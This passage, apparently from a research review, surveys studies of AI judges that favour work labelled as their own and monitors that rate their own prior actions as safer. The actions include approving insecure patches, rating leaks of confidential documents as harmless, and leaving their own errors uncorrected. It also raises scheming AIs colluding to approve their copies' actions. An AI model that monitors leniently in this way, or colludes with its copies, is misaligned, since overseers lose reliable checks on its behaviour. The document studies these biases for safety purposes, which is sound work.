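For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs of sets for each judge, matching a set the judge had chosen with one another model had chosen. The judge's blind scores for the two sets had to be within 0.25 points on average and within 1 point on each criterion. The judge then scored each set separately, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model".

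| Actual source | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The scores depend on the column and hardly at all on the row. The regression for this experiment expresses the same pattern:

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + judge + set

*Label* is 1 for "your own selection" and 0 for "another language model", while *actual* is 1 if the judge really chose the set and 0 if it did not. The last coefficient, β_LA, measures whether the label's effect depends on who actually chose the set. The estimates were 0.43 for the label, 0.02 for the actual source and −0.01 for the combination, and only the label estimate differed reliably from zero. The rating is 4.48 for another model's set with a true label. Falsely labeling that set "your own" adds 0.43, giving 4.91. For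 the judge's own set with a true label, all three coefficients apply, giving 4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92.

Chae and colleagues matched the pairs so that the judge's own sets and the others started with nearly equal scores. The tiny coefficient for the actual source therefore confirms that the matching worked and is not further evidence against self-preference. The new finding is that the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. It raised the scores for all four criteria, by 0.57 points for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence.

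All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label than under the other label. The next table gives the change in each judge's average score relative to its blind scores.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
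| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, a pattern Chae and colleagues call bidirectional. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for work labelled as their own but did not lower them for work labelled as another model's. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, so the penalty on other models' work accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

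Comparing labelled scores with blind scores isolates the effect of the label a little less well than comparing the two labels, because only the labelled prompts included a statement that the set had been chosen as the most useful for writing a single story. This statement could have raised or lowered scores under both labels, and might explain why Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both.

### Research proposals and the exception for feasibility

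Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with research proposals, which are closer to what AI evaluators might assess in practice. The ten models wrote 90 proposals on three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in the same style. The judges then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 on a review form, using 85 pairs whose overall blind scores differed by at most 0.5 points.

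| Criterion | Change under "own" label compared with "other" label |
|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 |
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

The effect is again independent of the actual source, but it is smaller. A change of 0.20 points is about 2% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale, whereas 0.43 points is 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale. The judges rated proposals that were supposedly their own higher for novelty and excitement but lower for feasibility.

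Chae and colleagues conclude that an "own" label doesn't simply make a judge more favourable. One possible explanation is that reviewers often regard novel ideas as harder to carry out, so a label that makes a proposal seem more novel could also make it seem less feasible. But the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the other three significant effects in the table. Its *p*-value is 0.016, above the 0.01 threshold that a common correction for testing five criteria would set, so it needs a second experiment before it can support a theory.

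### Higher ratings, but the same corrections

A story element or a research proposal has no correct score, so a judge may have little besides the label to decide a close case. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, instead used answers that can be right or wrong. They gave models a proposed answer and changed only one line of the prompt, which attributed the answer to the model itself, attributed it to another assistant, or said the source was not disclosed. The researchers supplied all the answers, so the attribution to the model itself was always false.

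Some prompts asked the model to rate the answer's reliability from 1 to 7. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.10 points higher on average (95% interval 0.06 to 0.16) when the prompt attributed it to the model than when it attributed it to another assistant. Compared with leaving the source undisclosed, attributing the answer to the model raised its score by about 0.06 points, and attributing it to another assistant lowered its score by about 0.05, though the decrease could be due to chance.

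Some models showed larger effects than the average. GPT-4o mini's reliability ratings averaged 4.34 for answers labelled as its own, 4.30 for answers from an undisclosed source and 3.93 for answers from another assistant. The gap between its ratings of itself and of the other assistant came almost entirely from marking down the other assistant, as with GPT-5.5 in the story task.

Other prompts asked the model for the correct answer and let it keep or replace the proposed one. In the matched comparison, all 34 versions with enough usable replies corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Satla and Nagaraj warn of a ceiling effect. When models catch every error, the test can't show whether a label would make them miss a harder one.

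Satla and Nagaraj therefore added 60 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning problems. In one, a meeting has moved to 11 am tomorrow, 16 October 1924, and the model has to give today's date. The proposed answer, 17 September, is wrong. The table shows three groups of models, which they tested with different settings. The figures cover only questions where the proposed answer was wrong. Each is the result under the "own" label minus the result under the "other assistant" label, with the 95% interval in brackets.

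| Group | Change in rating, in points out of 7 | Change in wrong answers corrected, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.18) | +0.1 (−1.3 to 1.5) |
| 10 versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14) | +1.5 (−1.0 to 4.3) |
| 13 versions of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.2 (−0.8 to 1.4) |

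None of the groups corrected errors presented as its own reliably more or less often than errors presented as another assistant's. For the 18 versions in the first group, the interval rules out correcting their own errors less often by more than about 1.3 points. These versions corrected wrong answers 1.4 points less often when the answers were presented as their own than when the source was undisclosed, with an interval that only just excludes zero. They also corrected answers presented as another assistant's 1.7 points less often than undisclosed ones, so naming any source seems to have made them slightly more inclined to accept the answer.

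The rating gap was smaller or absent in the two groups of mostly newer models. That may be progress, but both groups contain only OpenAI models, and their settings differed from each other. The comparison therefore can't show that newer models in general are less sensitive to the label. GPT-5.5 also had a clear gap of 0.32 points in the story task.

Satla and Nagaraj offer two explanations for why the ratings changed and the corrections did not. The label may affect only the number a model reports, while other factors determine whether the model keeps the answer. Alternatively, the label may affect both, but strong evidence about the right answer may outweigh its effect on corrections. They suggest testing this with questions of increasing difficulty. If the second explanation is right, the label should start to affect corrections as the evidence gets weaker. They also note that even a small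 change in a rating could matter when two answers are nearly tied or one is close to a pass mark.

In both this experiment and the one on story elements, the judge was told outright that the work was its own, rather than left to infer it from the layout of the conversation.

### Model names and the missing human label

Naming the other model can also affect ratings. In 2025, Saraf and colleagues showed three commercial AI judges blog posts written by LLMs, with no author, the true author or a false author named. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations. Using the phrase "another language model" instead of a name avoids this problem.

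These studies can't show whether a judge treats AIs and humans differently. Saraf and colleagues, Chae and colleagues, and Satla and Nagaraj changed the stated source but never named a human as the source. Laurito and colleagues and Xu and colleagues included human writing but didn't tell the judges who had written it. Chen and colleagues compared only models, also without labels.

Adding "a person's selection" to the experiment on story elements would help show whether GPT-5.5 judges humans and other AIs by the same standard. GPT-5.5 marked down only the work attributed to another language model. If it also marked down a person's selection by about as much, it would be marking down everyone except itself. If it left the person's score unchanged, the penalty would apply specifically to other AIs. The existing data fit both outcomes equally well.

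## Actions that appear in the evaluator's own conversation

An AI agent checking its own recent work usually isn't told that the work is its own, because the work already appears in the conversation as one of the agent's turns. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this placement makes a model judge the work more leniently. They define self-attribution bias as the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears to be the evaluator's own.

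### Three layouts for the same action

For example, the model might be asked to rate a patch, a small change to a program that should fix a bug. In the baseline layout, a new conversation opens with a user message containing the patch and a request for a rating. In the previous-turn layout, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In the same-turn layout, one assistant reply contains both the patch and the rating.

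Khullar and colleagues also varied who produced the action. In on-policy tests, the model rated its own work, while in off-policy tests it rated fixed material from another model or a person. The researchers placed this fixed material in the assistant turn as if the model had written it, a technique called prefilling. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples like these and then use them on live actions, so they would misjudge their monitors if the two kinds of test gave different results.

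The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They range from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The main tasks were these:

| Task | What the models rated | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for bugs from SWE-bench, a public set of real programming problems | The evaluator or another model |
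| Code risk | Patches that contained planted security flaws | The evaluator or another model |
| Computer use | Actions in 200 simulated situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails | The researchers' fixed examples |
| Confidential email | An assistant's actions at a simulated company, including leaks to outsiders | The evaluator |

For code correctness, the researchers picked bugs that an older model had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. They then used the software's own tests to determine whether each patch worked.

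### Higher ratings for faulty code

In the baseline layout, ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When models rated their own patches, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. Out of every 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the ratings put about 1 in the wrong order in the baseline layout, 8 in the previous-turn layout and 11 in the same-turn layout.

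The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of its own failing patches more than its ratings of its own working ones. Suppose failing patches average 3 out of 10 in the baseline layout and working patches average 8. If both averages rise by a point, a developer can raise the pass mark by a point and keep the same accuracy. If the failing average rises by three points and the working average by one, to 6 and 9, many individual scores will overlap and no pass mark can restore the original accuracy.

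Some of this pattern could come from the scale, since a working patch that already scores 9 has little room to rise. The result would then be less interesting as psychology, but the monitor would be just as unreliable.

### Approved flaws and leaked documents

The code risk task included only insecure patches, so it measured leniency rather than the ability to tell good code from bad. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the layout presented it as the monitor's own. Approvals rose most in the previous-turn layout. A fivefold increase could be a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, which would be very different problems for a developer.

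The most extreme changes came from the email task. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes this large in the other direction were five to ten times less common. As with Deepseek Reasoner's ratings of political statements, a small change in the average could hide reversals like these.

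For the computer-use ratings, Khullar and colleagues left out cases where a model denied taking the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. This makes sense for measuring a change in ratings, but a model that disowns a harmful action has probably noticed the harm. The remaining cases may therefore make the models look more lenient than they would be in use.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more tokens for hidden reasoning before it rated the risky code did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from how the layout affects the evaluation, rather than from too little reasoning. In some cases the bias did weaken as the reasoning got longer, perhaps because a long stretch of new text made the earlier action seem less like the model's own. The test covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't establish how reasoning affects the bias in general.

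Safety researchers have worried that a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might deliberately approve its copies' harmful actions. Khullar and colleagues think deliberate collusion is very unlikely to explain their results, but the effect on oversight is similar. If a monitor excuses its own model's actions, that is therefore weak evidence of scheming, and a monitor could still do this even if its developer has ruled out scheming.

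### Naming the author in words

In one part of their study, Khullar and colleagues came close to testing whether an evaluator judges an action differently when told who performed it. They kept the insecure patches in the baseline layout and changed only the stated source. The prompt attributed the patch to the evaluator or to another model, or named no author. Each model's average risk ratings under these three prompts were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Its ratings were much lower than under any of the three prompts when it had actually written the patch and the patch appeared in its own turn.

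The typical difference is at most half a point, or 5% of the scale. A difference that large would not be negligible, since the "own" label that Chae and colleagues used on creative selections moved scores by about 7% of their scale. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Khullar and colleagues show that the wording matters much less than the layout, not that it has no effect.

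A later test with a newer model found almost no effect of the wording. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review an earlier verdict for bias and then decide again. The prompt described the verdict either as the model's own or as a different model's. Across seven types of bias, with 500 cases each, the results under the two descriptions differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, or four cases, and neither description gave consistently higher results. The model saw only which answer the earlier verdict had picked, with no reasoning to recognise or defend. For three of the seven types, the results were above 98% under both descriptions, so the description had little room to make a difference.

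Neither study shows whether an evaluator treats a human differently from an AI. Khullar and colleagues mention a prompt that attributes the work to a human, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports a separate result for it. The half-point figure covers only prompts that attribute the work to "you", to "another model" or to no stated author. A monitor might still rate a leaked document differently if the prompt said an employee had sent it.

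The baseline layout also implies a source, because a patch in a user's message could look like the user's work, even though the prompt calls it only "a proposed code patch". Models that tend to agree with users might then rate it more generously, which would make the measured self-attribution bias smaller than the true bias. A test that presented the patch as a tool's output could check this.

### Someone else's work in the model's own turn

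The layout had much less effect when the evaluator had not generated the work in the assistant turn. In the code correctness task, off-policy AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn layouts, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 on-policy. A developer who tested the monitor only on another model's patches would conclude that the layout was safe, but would get the lower AUROC when the monitor judged its own patches in use.

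The paper is unclear about which monitors these numbers compare. The plot caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, while the text presents Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor for all four figures. If the caption is right, the comparison changes the evaluator as well as whether the evaluator is rating its own code. Better evidence comes from a grid in which the models rated their own and each other's patches. The bias was strongest where the evaluator and the author were the same model, for both correctness and security risk.

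In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked the authors whether monitors really go easier on themselves than on other models, since some models may simply write better code. The reader proposed a comparison for any two models A and B, where *S*(A, B) is how suspicious A is of B's actions:

leniency towards self = ½ [*S*(A, B) + *S*(B, A)] − ½ [*S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B)]

Each model appears once as judge and once as author in both halves of the comparison, so a strict judge or a careless author affects both halves equally. For example, if the two models give each other's actions 5 and 4 and their own actions 3 and 4, the averages are 4.5 and 3.5, a difference of one point of leniency.

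The authors replied with the full grid of ratings. Models were hardly more lenient towards their own code in the baseline layout, but clearly so in the layouts that implied authorship. The reader accepted this as a yes. The ratings are also evidence, at least in part, against another reader's suggestion that the effect might come from having the same content in the conversation twice, because repetition should affect another model's patch just as much.

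The first reader also raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. Most judges gave GPT-5's patches no better baseline scores than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The reader wondered whether the task was too easy or the ratings carried little information. That is hard to reconcile with a baseline AUROC of 0.99, which is very high for a model that reads code without running it. The selection of bugs might have narrowed the difference between the two models' patches, but the 0.99 needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as typical.

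Computer use is an exception to the general pattern. Its ratings fell noticeably in the self-attributed layouts, even though the researchers had supplied all the actions. A click on a link looks much the same whoever makes it, so the model may have had less evidence that the action wasn't its own.

Models can sometimes tell that text in their own turn came from elsewhere. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as a preference for small independent games over blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never disowned a reply it had written. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. An off-policy test may therefore find little bias because the model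 doesn't fully treat the inserted action as its own.

Wang and colleagues also asked models whether they had written the earlier turns in long coding tasks. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to answer yes when the work had succeeded than when it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always answered no, including for most of its own successful work. A model's answers about authorship are therefore a poor measure of whether it recognises its work, and may partly reflect whether the work succeeded.

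The bias may also come from a less explicit form of recognition. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read replies to 20 prompts. Each of five chat models was less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest when the reply was in the assistant turn, and the version without chat training showed no such gap. Similarly, the bias in the code tasks was strongest when the model had written the patch and the patch was in its own turn. But the experiment included no ratings of quality or risk, so it does not show whether lower uncertainty makes a model more lenient.

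### The 2025 version and the role of belief

An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), put more emphasis on what models believe, describing a bias towards "actions they think they have just taken". Its main example was a set of 65 high-risk computer-use situations, such as clicking a phishing link. The average risk rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 when the model was asked after supposedly taking the action. The abstract reports this drop as 20%, but a fall from 82 to 61 is about 25%.

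The earlier version used the same layouts, and its data show how much the effect varies between tasks. In the previous-turn layout, 57.3% of ratings of ethics essays became more lenient and 14.6% became stricter. For multiple-choice ethics questions, 48.0% became more lenient and 40.8% became stricter. The text describes the same-turn layout as having the strongest effect on computer use, but the table gives a drop of 15.6 points for that layout and 20.4 for the previous-turn layout.

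On multiple-choice questions, models rated every option, picked one, and rated the options again. An equal gain for all options could have come from seeing any option already filled in, so as a control, the researchers checked whether the picked option gained more than the others. Models also became highly confident in their picks on 1,000 invented questions with no valid answer. Working out the right answer can't explain that increase, because these questions had no right answer.

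The scores for individual models are harder to interpret. Both versions of the study rank ten models by how their ratings of essays changed, from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B, and label the negative end "self-critical". Seven of the ten scores are negative, so by that label most of the models are harsher on themselves, which contradicts the percentages for the same kind of task. The scores may instead be changes in rated harmfulness, in which case a negative score means more leniency and the label is backwards. Until someone clarifies the sign, we can't tell from the ranking which models are most biased.

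The 2026 paper shifts the emphasis to layout, mainly because of the test with stated authors. If believing "I wrote this" were enough, telling the model so should have produced much of the effect. But a model may not believe such a statement, and an action in its own turn could be more convincing. The weak off-policy results also count against layout alone as the explanation. The data best fit a combination in which the work has to be in the model's own turn and look like something the model would have produced. Whether that amounts to a belief is hard to test with ratings.

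### Errors that models correct only for the user

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar asymmetry in how models correct mistakes. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer supplied is 3. When the 3 is in the user's message, the model points out the mistake and answers 2. When the 3 is in the model's own reply, the model ends the reply without correcting it. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

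blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn and 28% when it is in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Across 14 open-source models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to real ones from model-written solutions. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

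Tsui traces the cause to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the median reply contained no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". Two collections written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. The models were evidently able to correct many of these errors but didn't do so without that cue.

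The blind spot is probably different from self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, whereas Tsui's models had to interrupt their own reply without being asked to check it. A user's message that contains a wrong answer invites a correction. This difference may explain why errors from elsewhere had such a large effect in Tsui's tests and such a small one in the code correctness task. Tsui attributes the result to conversational role, not authorship, because the experiment can't separate the two.

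The headline figure also comes from errors that the researcher inserted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, however the conversation was arranged. This evidence suggests that moving a model's work to a fresh conversation would help catch some of its errors, but not most of them.

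Models are also less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another LLM, and answered again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

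In an easier task about odd and even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for answers it had actually given, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

### Fresh reviews and newer models

The closest later test of the layouts gave a weaker result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work, made up of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then added five errors to each. The model reviewed them either in the conversation that produced them or in a fresh one with only the finished text. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors it found.

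| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, text only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, but its lead over a single same-conversation review could be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). Song reported that lead as significant in the first version of the paper. The revised version leaves out one of the three same-conversation runs because Song could not confirm that its records were unedited model output. The lead would still be significant if that run were included.

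This isn't a direct replication, because the planted errors were not the model's own. Khullar and colleagues' off-policy results suggest that the difference would be small in that case. The model also had to find errors rather than rate them, and the two conversations differed in length as well as implied author.

No one seems to have repeated the full comparison of layouts and authors on newer models. The models in Khullar and colleagues' study all date from 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded. The tasks were also short. In a real coding session, an agent may take hundreds of actions, which could strengthen the bias by adding more of the model's own work to the conversation. The software may also shorten the early part of the conversation to save space, which could weaken the bias by removing the action being judged.

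The study includes few cases where a model chose serious misconduct without heavy prompting. In the email task, for example, the simulated company was threatening to replace the assistant. Khullar and colleagues say it is unclear how much the bias would matter if a model did something extremely harmful during a long, realistic task.

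## Why a label changes the verdict, and when it should

An author label shifts AI evaluators' verdicts by anywhere from less than one percentage point, for agreement with political statements, to 34 points, for choices between literary texts. Much of this range comes from differences in how the studies measured verdicts, so a larger figure doesn't always mean a stronger reaction to the label.

### The same label weight can give very different figures

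A simple model of choice separates how much a judge cares about the label from how close the decision was. Let *q* be how much better the AI text seems to the judge than the human text, and let *b* be the weight of the two labels together:

log-odds of choosing the AI text = *q* − *b* with correct labels, or *q* + *b* with reversed labels

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%. In the first study by Haverals and Martin, models chose GPT-4's text 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with reversed labels. These are log-odds of −0.86 and +0.58, and *b* is half the difference between them, about 0.72. Their midpoint, −0.14, estimates *q*, so the judges saw almost no difference in quality overall.

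Now suppose the AI text is clearly better, with a *q* of 3. The same *b* gives log-odds of 2.28 and 3.72, or probabilities of about 91% and 98%. The judge gives the label as much weight as before, but the swing falls from 34 points to 7.

| Evaluators and labels | Swing | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| People, with Queneau and GPT-4 named | 13.7 points | 0.28 |
| Models, with Queneau and GPT-4 named | 34.3 points | 0.72 |
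| Models, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 23.1 points | 0.47 |
| Models judging texts by fourteen models, writers named | 25.8 points | 0.53 |

These values of *b* are probably too low for a typical pair, because averaging over easy and close decisions understates the label's weight. In the styles where the models' blind choices were fairly even, the swing was 48 points, which implies a *b* of about 1.05. The same *b* predicts a swing of 11 to 20 points for pairs with blind splits between 95–5 and 90–10. The observed swing in the lopsided styles was 16 points, so a single value of *b* can account for both results.

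The same reaction to a label looks smaller when evaluators score each text separately than when they choose between two. Suppose a human label adds 0.1 points on a five-point scale and an AI label subtracts 0.1. Swapping the labels on a pair of texts then changes the gap between their scores by 0.4 points. If the unlabelled gaps average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, evaluators choose the AI text 34% of the time when the labels are correct and 66% of the time when they are swapped.

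The label seems to have mattered less for the political statements. Germani and Spitale found blind agreement near 95%, high enough for a label to lower it substantially. Because only one text has a label here, the comparable shift is half the literary *b*, or 0.36. If agreement followed the same curve as choices, that shift would lower 95% to 93%. The LLM label lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by only about half a percentage point, which corresponds to a shift of 0.1.

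A clear error has the same effect as a large *q*, but only if the judge can see it. In Satla and Nagaraj's experiment, models corrected wrong answers equally often whether the prompt attributed those answers to them or to another assistant. Models are poor at spotting individual letters, so the lipogram's errors did little to reduce the label's effect.

The wording of a label also matters, and sometimes a single *b* cannot describe its effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered test in which models rated the same political arguments under different organisations' names. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil rights argument, the scores were 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. A constant preference for one organisation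 would have produced the same gap both times. The model seems to have reacted to whether the argument suited its supposed author. The label "AI" may have a similar effect if a judge expects AI to be good at some kinds of writing and bad at others.

### Human attitudes and preference training

Haverals and Martin suggest two explanations that they did not test: models may have learned their preference for human authors from text in which the word "AI" often appears near criticism, and training on human preferences may have strengthened it.

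Labels shift models' and people's judgments of fiction and health answers in the same direction, but the effects of labels often differ in detail, which suggests that models haven't simply copied human attitudes. Nahar and colleagues found that a human label made people, but not models, much more forgiving of fallacious comments. In the crash vignettes, GPT-4 rated a driverless car's action as less intentional than a human driver's, whereas people rated it as more intentional.

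Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give another reason for doubt in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research that had found close agreement between GPT-3.5 and people, and made small edits that changed the meaning. In one scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. People rated this −2.36, but +1.22 when the neighbour was changed to an elderly mosquito. GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed, from −3.47 to −3.28. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning.

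This counts against the idea that models reproduce human psychology, but they may still associate the phrase "AI-generated" with the tone of the texts where it usually appears. That simpler explanation does not easily account for the "award-winning AI" label, since adding such a flattering description reduced the swing by only a few points compared with plain "AI-authored".

Preference training could also teach models to defer to people. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas with seven-point answer scales. They recorded a model's usual answer, then presented a different answer as the earlier choice of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the new answer if it became more probable than the original. GPT-4o adopted 44% of the answers attributed to the user and 17% of those attributed to another AI, as deference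 to people would predict. But it adopted 91% of those attributed to itself, which deference to people can't explain.

The differences were much smaller in the newer models, where the gap between "own" and "another AI" ranged from 5 to 27 points, compared with 31 to 74 in the older ones. Wang and Koch connect this to efforts to train models out of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users.

The advice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is also evidence against a general distrust of AI sources. When Gemma 3 12B was told that another LLM disagreed with it, it lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as the other model's stated accuracy justified. None of these studies tested the effect of preference training more directly by giving a model the same labelled texts before and after that training.

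### The label as a shortcut

A judge that can't easily tell which text is better may use the author as a clue. If so, *b* should grow as the content gets harder to judge. Larger swings in close pairs are not enough to show this, because a constant *b* produces them too.

Marioriyad and colleagues found that swapping human and LLM labels shifted both judges' choices about four times as much on stories as on factual answers. Unless the factual pairs had a much larger gap in quality than the story pairs, the judges gave the label more weight on stories.

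The results for the political statements are harder to explain. Nobody can settle a dispute about healthcare systems by inspecting one statement, yet the labels "a person" and "an LLM" hardly mattered. Perhaps the judges found these statements easy because they already agreed with nearly all of them. A test using statements the judges disagree about would show whether the shortcut explanation holds.

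### Recognising one's own work

Self-recognition might explain why judges favour their own output. If so, that preference should be stronger when the judge recognises the output as its own, and stronger still when the prompt names the author. Self-recognition can't, however, explain a preference for human labels.

The first prediction has some support. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges whether they had written each output. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 mean that a judge favoured itself. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own, and lower for those they didn't recognise. Familiar wording did not fully explain this, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs that each judge found most predictable.

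The causation could also run the other way, with a judge being more likely to "recognise" an answer as its own because it rates the answer highly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim earlier work as their own when it had succeeded.

The second prediction failed in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, but revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8% instead of increasing it. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much as their own. Shared preferences in style or evidence would explain that better than self-recognition.

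Any explanation of self-preference also has to allow for plain difficulty in judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg and colleagues propose a baseline for this:

self-preference = average of (preference for the judge's own wrong answer − preference for a comparable model's wrong answer)

A judge that is just struggling with a hard question should be misled by both wrong answers equally often, giving a result near zero, so only a positive result indicates that authorship matters.

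### Sticking to an earlier answer

People tend to defend a choice once they have made it, and models may have picked up a similar habit. If so, an evaluator should be more lenient towards an action in its own earlier turn than towards the same action merely labelled as its own. Khullar and colleagues found this pattern: placing the action in the evaluator's earlier turn had a much larger effect than stating that the evaluator had performed it.

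Kumaran and colleagues' control experiment supports the same account. Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer less than half as often when that answer was visible as when it was hidden. But when the prompt attributed the answer to another LLM of similar size, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was hidden (31.3%) or visible (33.2%). Seeing the answer therefore made Gemma more likely to keep it only when Gemma treated the answer as its own.

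Wang and Koch's results complicate this, because their models had never given the planted answers. Falsely telling a model that it had given an answer could lead it to adopt that answer, and for GPT-4o much of the effect depended on the word "your". On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 80.6% of the time after a sentence beginning "Note that your previous answer was", 13.3% when "your" was removed, and 10.8% when both "Note that" and "your" were removed. GPT-5.4 responded about equally to all the wordings.

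The two studies may differ because an insecure patch contains a flaw that a model can find, while a moral dilemma has no correct answer. Another result is also hard to explain by commitment, which should make a model defend its own answers more often than other answers. After a counterargument, GPT-4o kept about 24% of the planted answers it had adopted, whether the prompt had attributed them to GPT-4o, the user or another AI.

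The evidence therefore points to at least two processes, though neither has a confirmed mechanism. A mixture of learned associations and shortcuts could explain why evaluators prefer content labelled as human, while a model's leniency towards its own turn seems to depend on the model treating the content as its own.

### When the source is evidence of quality

An evaluator isn't necessarily wrong to use the label. If one source is right more often than another, a judge that can't fully check an answer should take this into account. Bayes' rule gives the correct weight:

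odds that the answer is right = odds based on the source × likelihood ratio from the content

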